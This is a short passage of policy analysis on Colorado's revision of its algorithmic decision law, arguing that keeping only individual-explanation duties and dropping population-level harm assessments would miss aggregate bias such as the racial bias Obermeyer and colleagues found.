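Businesses had some good arguments for revision. The assessments would have been expensive for small companies, and terms like "substantial factor" are open to the same disputes about scope as the terms in New York's law. But Colorado kept the duties that help people who already know about a bad decision and removed those that required companies to look for harm across many people. An explanation sent to one patient could not have revealed the racial bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found by comparing many patients' records.
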